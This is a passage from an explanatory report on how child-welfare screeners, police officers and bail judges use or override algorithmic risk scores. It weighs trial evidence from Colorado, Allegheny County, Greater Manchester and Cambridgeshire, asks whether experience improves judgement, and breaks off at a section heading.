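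If the system is right in 80 pursuits and the officer in 70, an officer who always keeps to the first choice gets ten fewer right than one who always follows the system. The experiment with Dutch officers could not show whether the officers or the system were more accurate, because no place was set as the correct answer. The field studies didn't compare the accuracy of officers' own predictions with that of the forecasts either.

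Officers also have trouble judging from experience whether the forecasts are accurate. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which an officer in a Philadelphia square came across a crime of the predicted kind in progress. The squares were so small, and violent crime so rare, that this is little evidence of whether the software worked. If a square had a 1 percent chance of a violent crime during a shift, ten times the chance in an ordinary square, an officer could patrol it for 50 shifts and still have a 60 percent chance of seeing none. The officer might reasonably think the forecast was useless, even though the software had identified an unusually dangerous place.

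Discounting a score protects people against errors that the practitioner can recognise. The English officers who cleared the woman on the most-wanted list corrected such an error. The Dutch probation service's risk scores also contained errors. An official told reporters that she could not rule out that people had received longer sentences or left prison too early because of them, though she thought it very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). A probation officer who rejected a wrong score would have been doing what the safeguard requires.

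Discretion does not protect against a wrong score when the practitioner makes the same mistake. If an officer already suspects young black men too readily, and the model was trained on years of stops by officers who did the same, the score will seem to confirm the officer's judgment. Selten and colleagues also point out that removing the bias from a model may have little effect, because the officers who most need correcting will disagree with its advice and may not follow it.

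Among scores that contradict their own opinion, practitioners with good judgement should reject wrong scores more often than right ones, while those who adhere selectively should reject both about equally. Allegheny County's software fault allowed a rough test, and screeners did discount many scores that were wrongly low. To run the same test on police, researchers would need each officer's first opinion, the forecast, the final decision and a reliable record of what happened. Police forces do not always know whether officers even look at a score. When the Dutch police withdrew a tool that predicted who would become violent, a spokeswoman said it was unclear whether officers were still using it, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023).

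## Do practitioners improve on the score?

Research on prediction gives agencies reason to doubt that staff should depart from a score. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas, for outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course or a parolee would reoffend. The formulas nearly always did as well or better. In 1996, William Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and found that the experts did clearly better in only eight. In child welfare, Haim and Vaithianathan cite Christopher Baird and Dennis Wagner (2000) as evidence that statistically built questionnaires predict risk better than workers' clinical judgement.

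A formula weighs the same facts in the same way every time, while experts vary from day to day and give vivid details too much weight. But most of these studies compare experts with a formula, so they don't show how well an expert decides after seeing the formula's answer.

Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. The formula might give a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes nearly every week. But the expert knows that he broke his leg this morning, an event too rare for the formula to include.

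Departing from the score should help when the practitioner has relevant information that the model lacks and weighs it well. Call screeners usually have this information because they have heard what the caller said, but weighing it well is harder. A screener who learns that a grandmother has moved in may treat this as a strong reason to override the score when it barely changes the danger to the child.

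Researchers call it "complementarity" when people using a score make better decisions than they would without it or by always following it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

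### The Colorado trial

The best evidence that staff protect children better with a score comes from a trial by Grimon and Mills in one of Colorado's largest counties (figures from the February 2026 version of their paper). The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers discussed the new referrals and chose which to investigate. They investigated about 30 percent of the referrals.

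Software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when it first came up. The team could open a screen that showed every child's score from 1 to 20 for households in one group, with the highest score displayed most prominently, but no scores for households in the other. Households kept their assignment if they were reported again, so Grimon and Mills could compare families whose scores were always available with families whose scores never were. Teams didn't have to look at the scores, but they recorded one in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one.

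The model estimated the chance of removal within two years, mainly from the family's past contact with child welfare. It did not use the current allegation. Teams could look up nearly all of the model's data themselves, so the score gave them a summary rather than new facts.

Grimon and Mills measured how the children fared by linking them to hospital and emergency room records from the whole state. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had connected with abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the referral because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. They then put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index", measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the children differ from one another.

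### Fewer injuries without more investigations

The table gives the main results. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if access to the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| High-priority visits per 100 children | 54.3 | −6.9 | 0.112 |
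| Visits for injury per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per 100 children | 13.7 | −1.6 | 0.335 |
| Substance-related visits per 100 children | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.063 |
| Visits for self-harm or assault per 100 children | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.142 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment per 100 children | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.585 |

Grimon and Mills report in their abstract that injury visits fell by 21 percent, although this change narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes is significant by itself. The effect on the harm index is significant because the index pools all six. Children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children, and the effect of access to the score was about a ninth of that gap.

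Much of the gain may have come from a few children. The published rates imply that, of the 47 children in the top one percent for hospital harm, about 31 were in the group without scores and about 16 were in the larger group with scores. Their harm ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean, so this difference could explain much of the fall in the average. When Grimon and Mills recorded only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the estimated fall was 0.038 and could easily have been due to chance. An agency would most want to prevent the worst cases, but a result that depends on so few children could have come out differently with slightly different luck.

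Access to the score did not lead teams to investigate more families, or to investigate high-scoring families more often. Grimon and Mills think that teams instead chose better among families with similar scores. Their main evidence comes from children whose referrals the teams closed. Nobody investigated these children after that first referral, so a difference in their later health mostly reflects which referrals the teams chose to close. When teams had the score, these children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower, which suggests that teams were closing safer cases. This estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

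Two other findings support this. When teams had access to the score, investigators recorded an injury for about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent otherwise. Investigators did not normally see the score. They recorded the injuries themselves, so the finding doesn't depend on hospital data. Among children who scored 16 or more, teams with access were better at picking out those with many hospital visits in the previous six months, even though they could not see medical records.

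If investigations did nothing to protect children, investigating riskier families would change which children the county visited but not how many were hurt. The fall in the overall index therefore implies that some investigations, or the services that followed them, prevented harm, although the trial did not test this directly.

### How firm the Colorado results are

Before the trial, Grimon and Mills registered the six hospital outcomes but not a way to combine them, so they were free to choose one afterwards. They report several methods, including a simple total of the six counts (p = 0.051), a total that counts each visit only once (p = 0.100), and one that weights the six outcomes by how they vary together (p = 0.045). The direction of the result is the same with every method, but its statistical significance depends on the method. The analysis of the worst one percent has a much lower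 p-value, 0.004, but they did not register that analysis either.

The random assignment also had errors. The partner that ran it accidentally overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills left out of their analysis. An attempted repair in March 2021 moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. It also made large sibling groups more likely to get scores if the records listed no mother. After Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings, the two groups looked alike on many characteristics. When they made the extreme assumption that the 80 children had none of the harmful visits, the effect fell to 0.041 and its p-value rose to 0.10.

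For 11 percent of the children assigned to have scores, the team tried to see the score but couldn't because of technical failures. These children fared about as well as those in the group without scores. That result is more favourable to the idea that the benefit came from the score, but there were too few of them to settle the matter.

Grimon and Mills found no clear effect on removals or new referrals. Removals were so rare that the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15 percent change. They concede that the result for new referrals is more surprising, since less abuse should lead to fewer reports. They argue that reports depend on who happens to see the child. They also point out that new referrals from the police, who tend to be reliable reporters, fell by 12.5 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

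The evidence on disparities is weaker still. Without the score, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had more hospital harm than other children. When workers had access to the score, the estimated gaps were 55 to 82 percent smaller, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to an error in a statistical command.

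The estimated fall in investigations of low-scoring Black children is based on small samples. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The paper gives the initial gap between low-scoring Black children and others as 60 percentage points in its text but 43 in its table of estimates. Grimon and Mills found no clear change in the version of the test they had registered in advance.

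### Why teams may have chosen better

Access to the score helped most in complicated cases, which is consistent with Grimon and Mills's suggestion that the score freed teams to concentrate on the current report. When the team's notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", access to the score lowered the harm index by about 0.1 standard deviations. In the remaining cases it made no difference. The same pattern appeared for discussions of 15 minutes or more and for children with a recent hospital visit.

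A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that children in the complicated cases suffered more harm in the first place, so there was more to prevent. The change in discussion was also modest. Grimon and Mills used software to predict from the notes whether a team had access to the score, and its predictions were only slightly better than chance.

Teams may also have asked how much a family would gain from another investigation, which the model does not estimate. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had had an investigation within the past year. For example, a boy might score 20 because of a long history, and an investigator might have seen him in March. If a neighbour reports the same untidy kitchen in May, a second visit may achieve little, even if the score is accurate. A girl with no history and a score of 3 may gain much more from a visit if a teacher has just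 seen a burn on her arm.

The law limits how far teams can follow the score. Colorado requires an investigation when a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. If the allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect under state law, the team should not investigate, even if the child scores 20. So teams that investigated high and low scorers equally often were not necessarily careless about risk.

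### Would the score alone have done better?

To show complementarity, a trial would need a third group of families for whom the score alone determined whether the county investigated. The law did not allow this, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened. They took the children whose scores staff had not seen, ranked them by score, and supposed that the county investigated the riskiest 30 percent. Staff investigated the same share, so this hypothetical rule would need no extra investigators.

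Where the rule and the staff agreed about a child, the researchers used the actual outcome. If staff had investigated a child whom the rule would have passed over, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This assumption favors the rule because it treats those investigations as useless. If the rule would have picked a child whom staff passed over, the researchers subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation from the harm the child actually suffered. Nobody knows the size of this benefit, so the researchers tried a wide range of values.

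Staff with the score did better than the rule if an investigation reduced a child's harm by one standard deviation or less, and about equally well if it reduced harm by more. One standard deviation is about twice the gap between children placed in foster care and the rest. At realistic benefits, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Grimon and Mills write in their abstract that the combination "would outperform" automation, which is too strong as a claim about child safety. The estimates do suggest that staff with the score did about as well as the rule, even though Grimon and Mills had given the rule every advantage.

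They also asked whether the county should have required teams to investigate more of the highest scorers. When teams couldn't see the score, the children who scored 20 and whose referrals they closed went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. The figure was only about 0.1 when teams could see the score, though the difference has a p-value of 0.07. Teams with access seem to have found most of the endangered children themselves, so a mandate would have added many investigations for little extra protection.

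Disparities are simpler to compare, because this requires only a list of the children the rule would select. The rule would have selected Hispanic and low-income children considerably more often than Colorado's teams did. Decisions by Allegheny County's screeners also had smaller disparities than the score alone would have produced.

### A county where only morning teams saw the score

Haim and Vaithianathan are more positive about the score and less positive about how staff used it. They studied a county in the western United States that introduced a very similar tool in December 2021. It also predicted removal within two years and left out the current allegation, but only morning teams could see the score. The data contain about 130,000 observations, each representing one child in one referral, from October 2020 to September 2023.

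Haim and Vaithianathan report small effects. Teams with access to the score investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families. When they did send someone to a low-risk family, they more often chose an informal assessment, which ends without an official finding against a parent. The researchers found no increase in investigations of high-risk families.

The effects faded after the first months, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned from the score and applied those lessons without looking at it, or that they may have kept looking but stopped taking much notice. They cannot tell which is right. They also suggest that the score may have become less accurate.

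The paper's data can't support firm conclusions about any of this. A difference-in-differences comparison requires knowing which referrals went to morning teams before the tool arrived, and the county's timestamps were too unreliable to show that. The paper presents this comparison as its main design, then says in its discussion that the data made it impossible.

The usable sample is also much smaller than 130,000. The main tables of screening decisions use 6,845 observations, and the appendix tables use about 22,800. The appendix's most detailed estimates imply that teams with access investigated high-risk referrals about 5 percentage points more often, but according to the text, high-risk investigations did not rise. One table shows fewer new referrals within two years when teams used the tool, and another shows more. The study is reasonable evidence that the score did not transform the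 county's decisions, but it provides little evidence about the smaller changes.

Haim and Vaithianathan also compared the score with staff decisions as predictors of removal. The score predicted removals within two years fairly well, while the decision to investigate hardly predicted them. They conclude that a policy based on the score would have performed better on average than the staff. They suggest that agencies consider investigating every high-scoring referral unless the team explains why not.

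### Removals or hospital visits as the measure

The two studies differ on how well the score performs alone, largely because they measure success differently. The developers built the model to predict removals, so measuring success by removals favours it. Screeners were deciding whether a particular report called for an investigation, and that decision can change what happens next.

Suppose a team closes a report about Mia, who scores 19, because an investigator saw her last month and the caller has nothing new to add. The same team investigates a report about Sam, who scores 4, because a teacher has seen bruises. After the visit, the man who hit Sam moves out. A year later, a court has removed Mia because of her older case, and Sam is safe at home. Judged by removals, the score was right about both children and the team was wrong, even though the team may have made the best decision each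 time.

The comparison also favours the score because a score from 1 to 20 can distinguish a slightly worrying family from a very worrying one, whereas a decision to investigate puts both in the same category.

Hospital records avoid much of this difficulty, because child welfare officials do not decide whether a child breaks an arm. But the records leave out neglect that never leads to a visit, and they include ordinary accidents. Harm could also seem to fall if families became afraid to take their children to hospital. Grimon and Mills found almost no change in the total number of visits, which makes that explanation unlikely.

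The score is informative by either measure. In Colorado, children with higher scores had more harm recorded by hospitals as well as more removals, so the model was predicting more than the agency's habits. But predicting which children are in danger is a different task from choosing which ones an investigation would help, and the older research comparing experts with formulas is mostly about prediction. A score could therefore predict removals better than staff do, as Haim and Vaithianathan found, even if staff who see the score choose investigations at least as well as a rule based on it.

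The small effects on decisions in the other county don't rule out a benefit to children. In Colorado the benefit appeared in hospital records, which Haim and Vaithianathan did not have.

The tool's developers were involved in both studies. Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the Colorado tool, and the centre supplied the scores and each family's random assignment. Grimon and Mills are economists who did not build the tool, but their trial belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan helps to lead. The hospital outcomes came from the state's hospital association, so Grimon and Mills's main result is somewhat independent of the developers.

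Vaithianathan also co-authored the other study, which does not identify who built that county's tool. A developer would presumably prefer to report large and lasting effects, so the small, fading ones are easier to believe. The claim that the score outperforms staff needs more scrutiny because it is in a developer's interest.

### Judges who override the score

Bail judges' overrides are easier to evaluate because the law gives these judges a narrower task, which is to release most defendants while limiting how many miss court or are arrested again before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a tool scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

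A judge might override the tool simply from a wish to release more people, which is a matter of preference rather than skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an imaginary rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among defendants the judge released − misconduct rate if the score had chosen the same share

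A positive result means that the judge's choices led to more missed hearings and arrests than the score's ranking would have. The rate under the score's ranking is hard to calculate, because nobody knows how defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The behaviour of the people they released shows roughly what to expect from all defendants below that score.

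On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, and that most would have done no worse by choosing at random. The other 10 percent did better than the score.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

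Following the tool more often doesn't necessarily help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to accept recommendations to detain, but that defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

These judges had less opportunity to improve on a score than Colorado's teams did. They usually decided before the hearing, from a short report that listed every risk factor the tool had used and a few details it had not, such as a full description of the charges. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. In Colorado, a group of workers heard the caller's full account, none of which was in the model, and discussed each referral until they all agreed on what to do.

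*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analysed a trial with a single judge and found that following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge made. Giving the judge the score made no clear difference to accuracy.

Sentencing is harder to assess than bail because judges may pursue several aims. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia, who often departed from the risk score to give young defendants lighter sentences. A judge may lawfully treat youth as a reason for mercy, but young people reoffend more often, so an analyst who counts only reoffending would record these departures as errors.

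## What professional experience adds

Agencies that let practitioners make the final decision are relying partly on their experience. People who defend this arrangement often treat three claims as one: that experienced staff rely less on the score, predict harm better, and are better at noticing when a score is wrong. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a detective with 20 years of service might ignore every forecast and still predict badly. A new recruit might follow most scores but immediately spot the absurd ones.

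### Senior and junior screeners in Allegheny County

Cheng and Chouldechova give the most direct evidence on reliance. They studied 28,736 referrals that Allegheny County received between December 2016 and December 2019, excluding those where staff had no choice. In their classification, "senior" screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and at least 300 afterwards. "Junior" screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300. They counted everyone else as temporary, because the county regularly hires extra people to help with the caseload.

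| Group | Screeners | Share of referrals | Rise in investigation rate per extra point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | 41% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Junior | 16 | 34% | 1.1 percentage points |
| Temporary | 49 | 25% | 0.7 percentage points |

The last column compares referrals with similar allegations and families, in the same month and under the same supervisor. Juniors' decisions tracked the score more closely than seniors' did. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance of an investigation rose by about 21 percentage points when a junior took the call and 15 when a senior did. Two otherwise similar referrals usually differ by only a few points of score, so the gap between juniors and seniors is small in daily work.

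The temporary staff don't fit the idea that experience lowers reliance on the score. They averaged about 150 referrals each over the three years, compared with more than 1,000 for each senior, yet their decisions were about as weakly related to the score as the seniors' were. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that seniors may have trusted their own judgement and that temporary staff may have seldom used the tool, but could not test this.

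The close match between junior staff's decisions and the score also doesn't prove that the score influenced them more than senior staff, since they may have learned to read a family's history much as the model does. There is no record of how junior staff decided without the tool, but the county has records of senior staff's decisions from before they had heard of it. An analyst could score those old referrals and see how closely the decisions matched the model.

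Seniors also investigated more families at every score. The estimates imply that, for otherwise similar referrals, the county was about 10 percentage points more likely to investigate at a score of 1 when a senior rather than a junior took the call, and about 4 points more likely at a score of 20. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of what later happened to the children, so they can't say whether the seniors' extra investigations protected anyone.

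Other research doesn't show a consistent effect of experience on caution. *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making*, a review of research on neglect cases, found a little evidence that experienced workers need more convincing before they intervene. But in *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, experts needed less convincing than untrained novices and identified more cases of abuse. Both patterns could be real because the decisions are different. For example, an experienced worker may readily send an investigator but still hesitate to support taking a child away.

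### What "senior" means here

Senior screeners' decisions matched the score less closely, which could reflect skill in reading records and judging callers. It could also reflect habit, since people who have worked for years without a score may carry on as before. The study can't separate the two explanations because every senior screener had learned the job before the tool existed.

The definition also excludes experience from previous careers. A junior might have spent 15 years investigating abuse before taking a job answering calls. The seniors are the people who stayed, and they may differ from colleagues who left.

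Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which might explain why seniors investigated more. The average score was almost the same for seniors (13.3) and juniors (13.0), so seniors were not simply getting families with worse records. But the score leaves out what the caller said, which supervisors may have used to assign cases. Cheng and Chouldechova propose that future studies count years of experience with the tool separately from years without it.

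### Experience and the faulty scores

Cheng and Chouldechova used the software fault that showed screeners wrong scores to test whether experience helps people notice errors. They studied 12,981 referrals from the fault period that did not carry the mandatory label. Referrals whose displayed score was too low were more likely to be investigated than referrals correctly showing the same score. The difference was 13.8 percentage points when a senior screener had taken the call, 14.8 for a junior and 14.0 for a temporary screener. When the displayed score was too high, no group clearly adjusted for it.

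De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired after the launch would compensate for the errors as well as their predecessors. These figures suggest that the newer hires did, although they had been in the job for two years at most. The estimates are imprecise enough that senior workers could still have done better by about 4 points.

But the juniors worked alongside seniors and could copy their habit of reading the records, and supervisors made the final decision on everyone's referrals. An office staffed only by people who had always used the tool might do worse.

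One result hints at an advantage for seniors. Among referrals with the mandatory label, supervisors were 5 percentage points less likely to approve an investigation if the score was too high and a senior had handled the call. There was no such drop when juniors or temporary staff had handled it. Cheng and Chouldechova think seniors may be better at explaining why a family doesn't need a visit. But there were only 1,494 of these referrals, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

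During the fault, a new screener could look up the correct information as easily as an experienced one. Experience may matter more when the evidence against a score comes from the call itself, for example when a child sounds coached.

### Police forecasts of repeat violence

Researchers can find out whether experienced staff predict better only if they know what happened after the prediction. Police records of domestic abuse in England and Wales come closer to showing this than the screening data do, because victims often call again.

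Since 2009, most officers who attend a domestic abuse call have worked through the DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-Based Violence) questionnaire. Its 28 standard items include whether the victim is injured and whether the abuser has threatened to kill the victim or has problems with drink or drugs. DASH has no formula for turning the answers into a rating. The officer considers the answers, uses their own judgement, and grades the case as standard, medium or high risk, with a high grade bringing protective services.

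Unlike Spanish officers, who receive a risk score from VioGén, these officers therefore produce the score themselves. Their grades show how well police predict with little statistical help, but not how they would respond to a computer's rating.

*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) found that officers predicted poorly, in some cases worse than chance. Grogger's slides on the same research, *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (2024), give figures for about 154,000 incidents of violence between male and female partners in Greater Manchester from 2014 to 2019. A prediction counted as correct if the officer graded the case high risk and police received another call within 12 months about serious violence or a sexual offence.

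Officers had given the high grade in only 11 percent of the cases that led to a call about a serious repeat incident. The grade's AUC was 51.5 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. These figures imply that officers gave the high grade in about 8 percent of the cases with no serious repeat. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that statistical models predicted better from the same answers, and better still from criminal histories.

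### When a prediction prevents the harm

A correct prediction can look like a mistake if the police act on it. Suppose an officer grades Anna's case high risk, a support worker helps her move, and her former partner never finds her. An analyst who saw a high grade and no further violence in the records would count the case as a false positive.

Protection may prevent another attack, which makes it hard to tell whether an officer judged the risk correctly. Researchers who study bail judges can get around a similar problem when courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Police forces don't assign officers that way, so Grogger and his co-authors used a machine-learning method called a causal forest, which compares similar cases with and without protection to estimate how much protection changed the chance of another attack in each case. They then estimated what would have happened without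 protection and judged the officers against that. This correction raised the officers' measured accuracy somewhat, but it remained low.

The method assumes that, among cases with the same recorded details, which ones received protection was effectively random. Grogger calls this a strong assumption, but defends it on the grounds that the records include every DASH answer and much else, and that any remaining differences may come from officers' hunches. But some hunches may be good. If an officer gives a woman a high grade because her hands are shaking, the records may not distinguish her from calmer women with the same answers. If she is in more danger than they are, and protection lowers her risk to theirs, the method would show no benefit from protection, and the officer's grade would look like a mistake.

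In *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Black, Grogger and colleagues (2023) estimated that pressing charges substantially reduced later violence but that the risk-assessment process had no discernible effect. If that is right, the process prevented few attacks, so it made few correct predictions look wrong. But the estimate does not settle the matter, because it also assumes that officers did not act on dangers missing from the records.

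Officers appear to have missed most of the dangerous cases, even with a generous allowance for attacks that protection prevented. If 125 of every 1,000 cases led to a serious repeat, roughly the rate implied by Grogger's slides, officers would have graded about 14 of those 125 as high risk and missed 111. They would also have graded as high risk about 72 cases in which nothing serious followed. If protection had prevented an attack in half of those 72, officers would have correctly identified 50 dangerous cases out of 161, still missing more than two-thirds.

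### What better officers do with extra information

According to Grogger's slides, death threats and injuries seemed to mislead officers. When the abuser had threatened to kill the victim, the chance of a high grade rose by 11.5 percentage points more than the estimated chance of serious repeat violence. When the victim had been injured, the difference was 8.4 points. Drink or drug problems predicted further violence and were present in nearly 40 percent of cases, but officers appeared to give them no weight. Grogger thinks officers give too much weight to rare, striking signs that fit their picture of a dangerous man and overlook common ones.

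An officer might reply that the victim of a threat to kill deserves protection even if such threats seldom lead to violence, because the consequences could be grave. The analysis counts all serious repeats equally, so it would treat that caution as an error. This argument doesn't explain why officers overlooked drink and drugs.

Officers also differ in how they use information the questionnaire leaves out. Grogger and colleagues found that using it improved the predictions of higher-skill officers but made those of lower-skill officers less accurate. The bail judges who overrode their tool showed a similar split. If the pattern holds more widely, an agency that tells all its staff to use their judgement will get better decisions from some and worse ones from others.

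In this research, "skill" means accuracy, not length of service. The slides compare only officers with at least 100 cases, so handling 100 cases is evidently not enough to make a typical officer a good forecaster. Without a comparison with new recruits, the data can't show whether officers started out even worse.

In *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025), the National Police Chiefs' Council acknowledged that frontline officers had applied DASH inconsistently and recommended a newer questionnaire, DARA. More than half of forces were still using DASH, according to a BBC information request cited in Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers 'snapshot' of risks*. The council also said that officers always use these tools alongside their professional judgement and experience. That is little reassurance given the Manchester figures, since officers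 there were already doing so.

*Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour* (College of Policing, 2022) reports that the proportion of officers who reached the same decision as a domestic abuse expert rose by 38 percent in a pilot of DARA. This is a better result than the old form achieved if the experts were right, but the comparison did not test that because it treated their opinion as the correct answer.

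### A memory test in Cambridgeshire

*Evidence vs. Professional Judgment in Ranking "Power Few" Crime Targets* tested whether police officers know where the trouble is, as they often say they do. A police commander visited 123 officers in Cambridgeshire, a mostly rural English county, in small groups. He asked some to list the ten worst streets in their area, first by number of crimes and then by the seriousness of those crimes. Forty others did the same for suspected offenders. The officers could not confer or look anything up. The researchers compared the lists with three years of police records.

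On average, officers got 23 percent of the streets right by number of crimes and 26 percent by seriousness. They got 9 percent of the most prolific suspects right and 5 percent of the most harmful. When six detectives pooled their knowledge, they named none of the ten most prolific suspects and one of the ten most harmful.

Longer-serving officers did no better at naming streets. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.05 with length of service and −0.10 with time spent in the local area, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The comparison covered about 70 officers, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Confidence didn't predict accuracy either. Officers in Cambridge and Peterborough did considerably better than those covering market towns and villages, perhaps because they passed the worst streets more often.

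The survey's scoring was harsh. Many officers named a group of cul-de-sacs in Peterborough that had 186 recorded crimes in three years, but this counted as a complete miss because the group ranked only 44th. Someone guessing at random among hundreds of streets would have got almost none right, so the officers did know a good deal. The survey shows that police need data to choose where to patrol, but it doesn't show that they judge forecasts poorly, since an officer who can't list ten streets from memory may still be able to spot a square in a forecast that makes no sense.

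### Why years of practice may not improve predictions

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the situation contains regular patterns and the expert has had the chance to learn them through practice and prompt feedback. A firefighter who senses that a floor is about to give way soon learns whether they were right, but a police officer who grades a case as standard risk may never hear about the family again, especially if a different officer takes the next call.

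Grogger cites a 2016 study of three police forces in England and Wales in which very few officers could recall any training specifically on risk assessment. Officers also received little supervision or feedback. Allegheny County's screeners, too, rarely learn how a case turned out. People in both jobs can spend years becoming faster and more confident without finding out which of their judgements were wrong.

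Mental health professionals seem to gain little accuracy from experience. In 2009, Paul Spengler and colleagues pooled studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more experience were more accurate by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 53 percent of the time.

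Experienced people may lose accuracy by relying less on advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than members of the public, and made worse forecasts as a result. So if senior staff in Allegheny did rely less on the score, that alone is not evidence that they judged cases better.

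But forecasting is only part of the work. Whittaker, in *How do child protection practitioners make decisions in real life situations?*, observed social workers and concluded that experience was important in developing their reasoning skills. An experienced worker may learn more from a frightened child or a hostile caller, which gives everyone who handles the case better information. Neither the Manchester analysis nor the Cambridgeshire survey would detect this benefit.

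### Learning the job with a score on the screen

Staff who have always had a score may never develop the judgement they need to question it. Gillingham and Humphreys raised this concern in their Queensland study and concluded that the state's decision-making forms tended to undermine the development of expertise. They observed staff at work but did not test their skill. Many staff filled in the forms after deciding, so obeying the result can't explain all of the harm. Time spent on paperwork, and managers who treated a completed form as proof of good practice, could also have contributed.

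People can also lose skills they already have. Professional baseball umpires became more accurate with robot assistance, then performed significantly worse once it was gone. An umpire's calls are much easier to check than a screener's, so a similar decline in a child protection office could go unnoticed for years.

During the Allegheny fault, recent recruits compensated for low scores as well as veterans did, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this worry. But those recruits were early in their careers, and experienced colleagues in their office still took four in ten calls.

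High turnover will steadily reduce the number of senior screeners, because nobody hired since August 2016 can count as senior under Cheng and Chouldechova's definition. If a fifth of the staff left each year, only about one of the 11 seniors would remain after ten years. Cheng and Chouldechova urge agencies to preserve senior screeners' knowledge through training. Turnover is also a reason to have a score, since it gives new screeners a summary of a long family history they don't yet know how to read. But an agency that depends on the score for this reason will have fewer people who can tell when it is wrong.

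New staff could build judgement faster if they found out how their cases ended. In a project the government commissioned in 2013, the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy, proposed giving English social workers this feedback and giving junior staff practice cases. In a practice case, the trainer already knows the outcome and can withhold the risk score until the trainee has decided.

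Nobody yet knows whether experience changes how much a score helps children. The Colorado trial can't show this because its roughly 170 workers worked in teams whose membership changed from day to day, and Grimon and Mills report that managers did not assign workers to teams at random. No study appears to have compared social workers or police officers trained with a score to those trained without one, on cases where neither group can see a score.

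Allegheny County may already have the data to partly answer whether experience improves screeners' judgment, in the locked risk and safety ratings that screeners made before they saw the score. An analyst could check whether senior screeners' ratings predicted later harm better than junior screeners' did, and whether the juniors' ratings improved as they gained experience.

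## How rules and screen design change reliance

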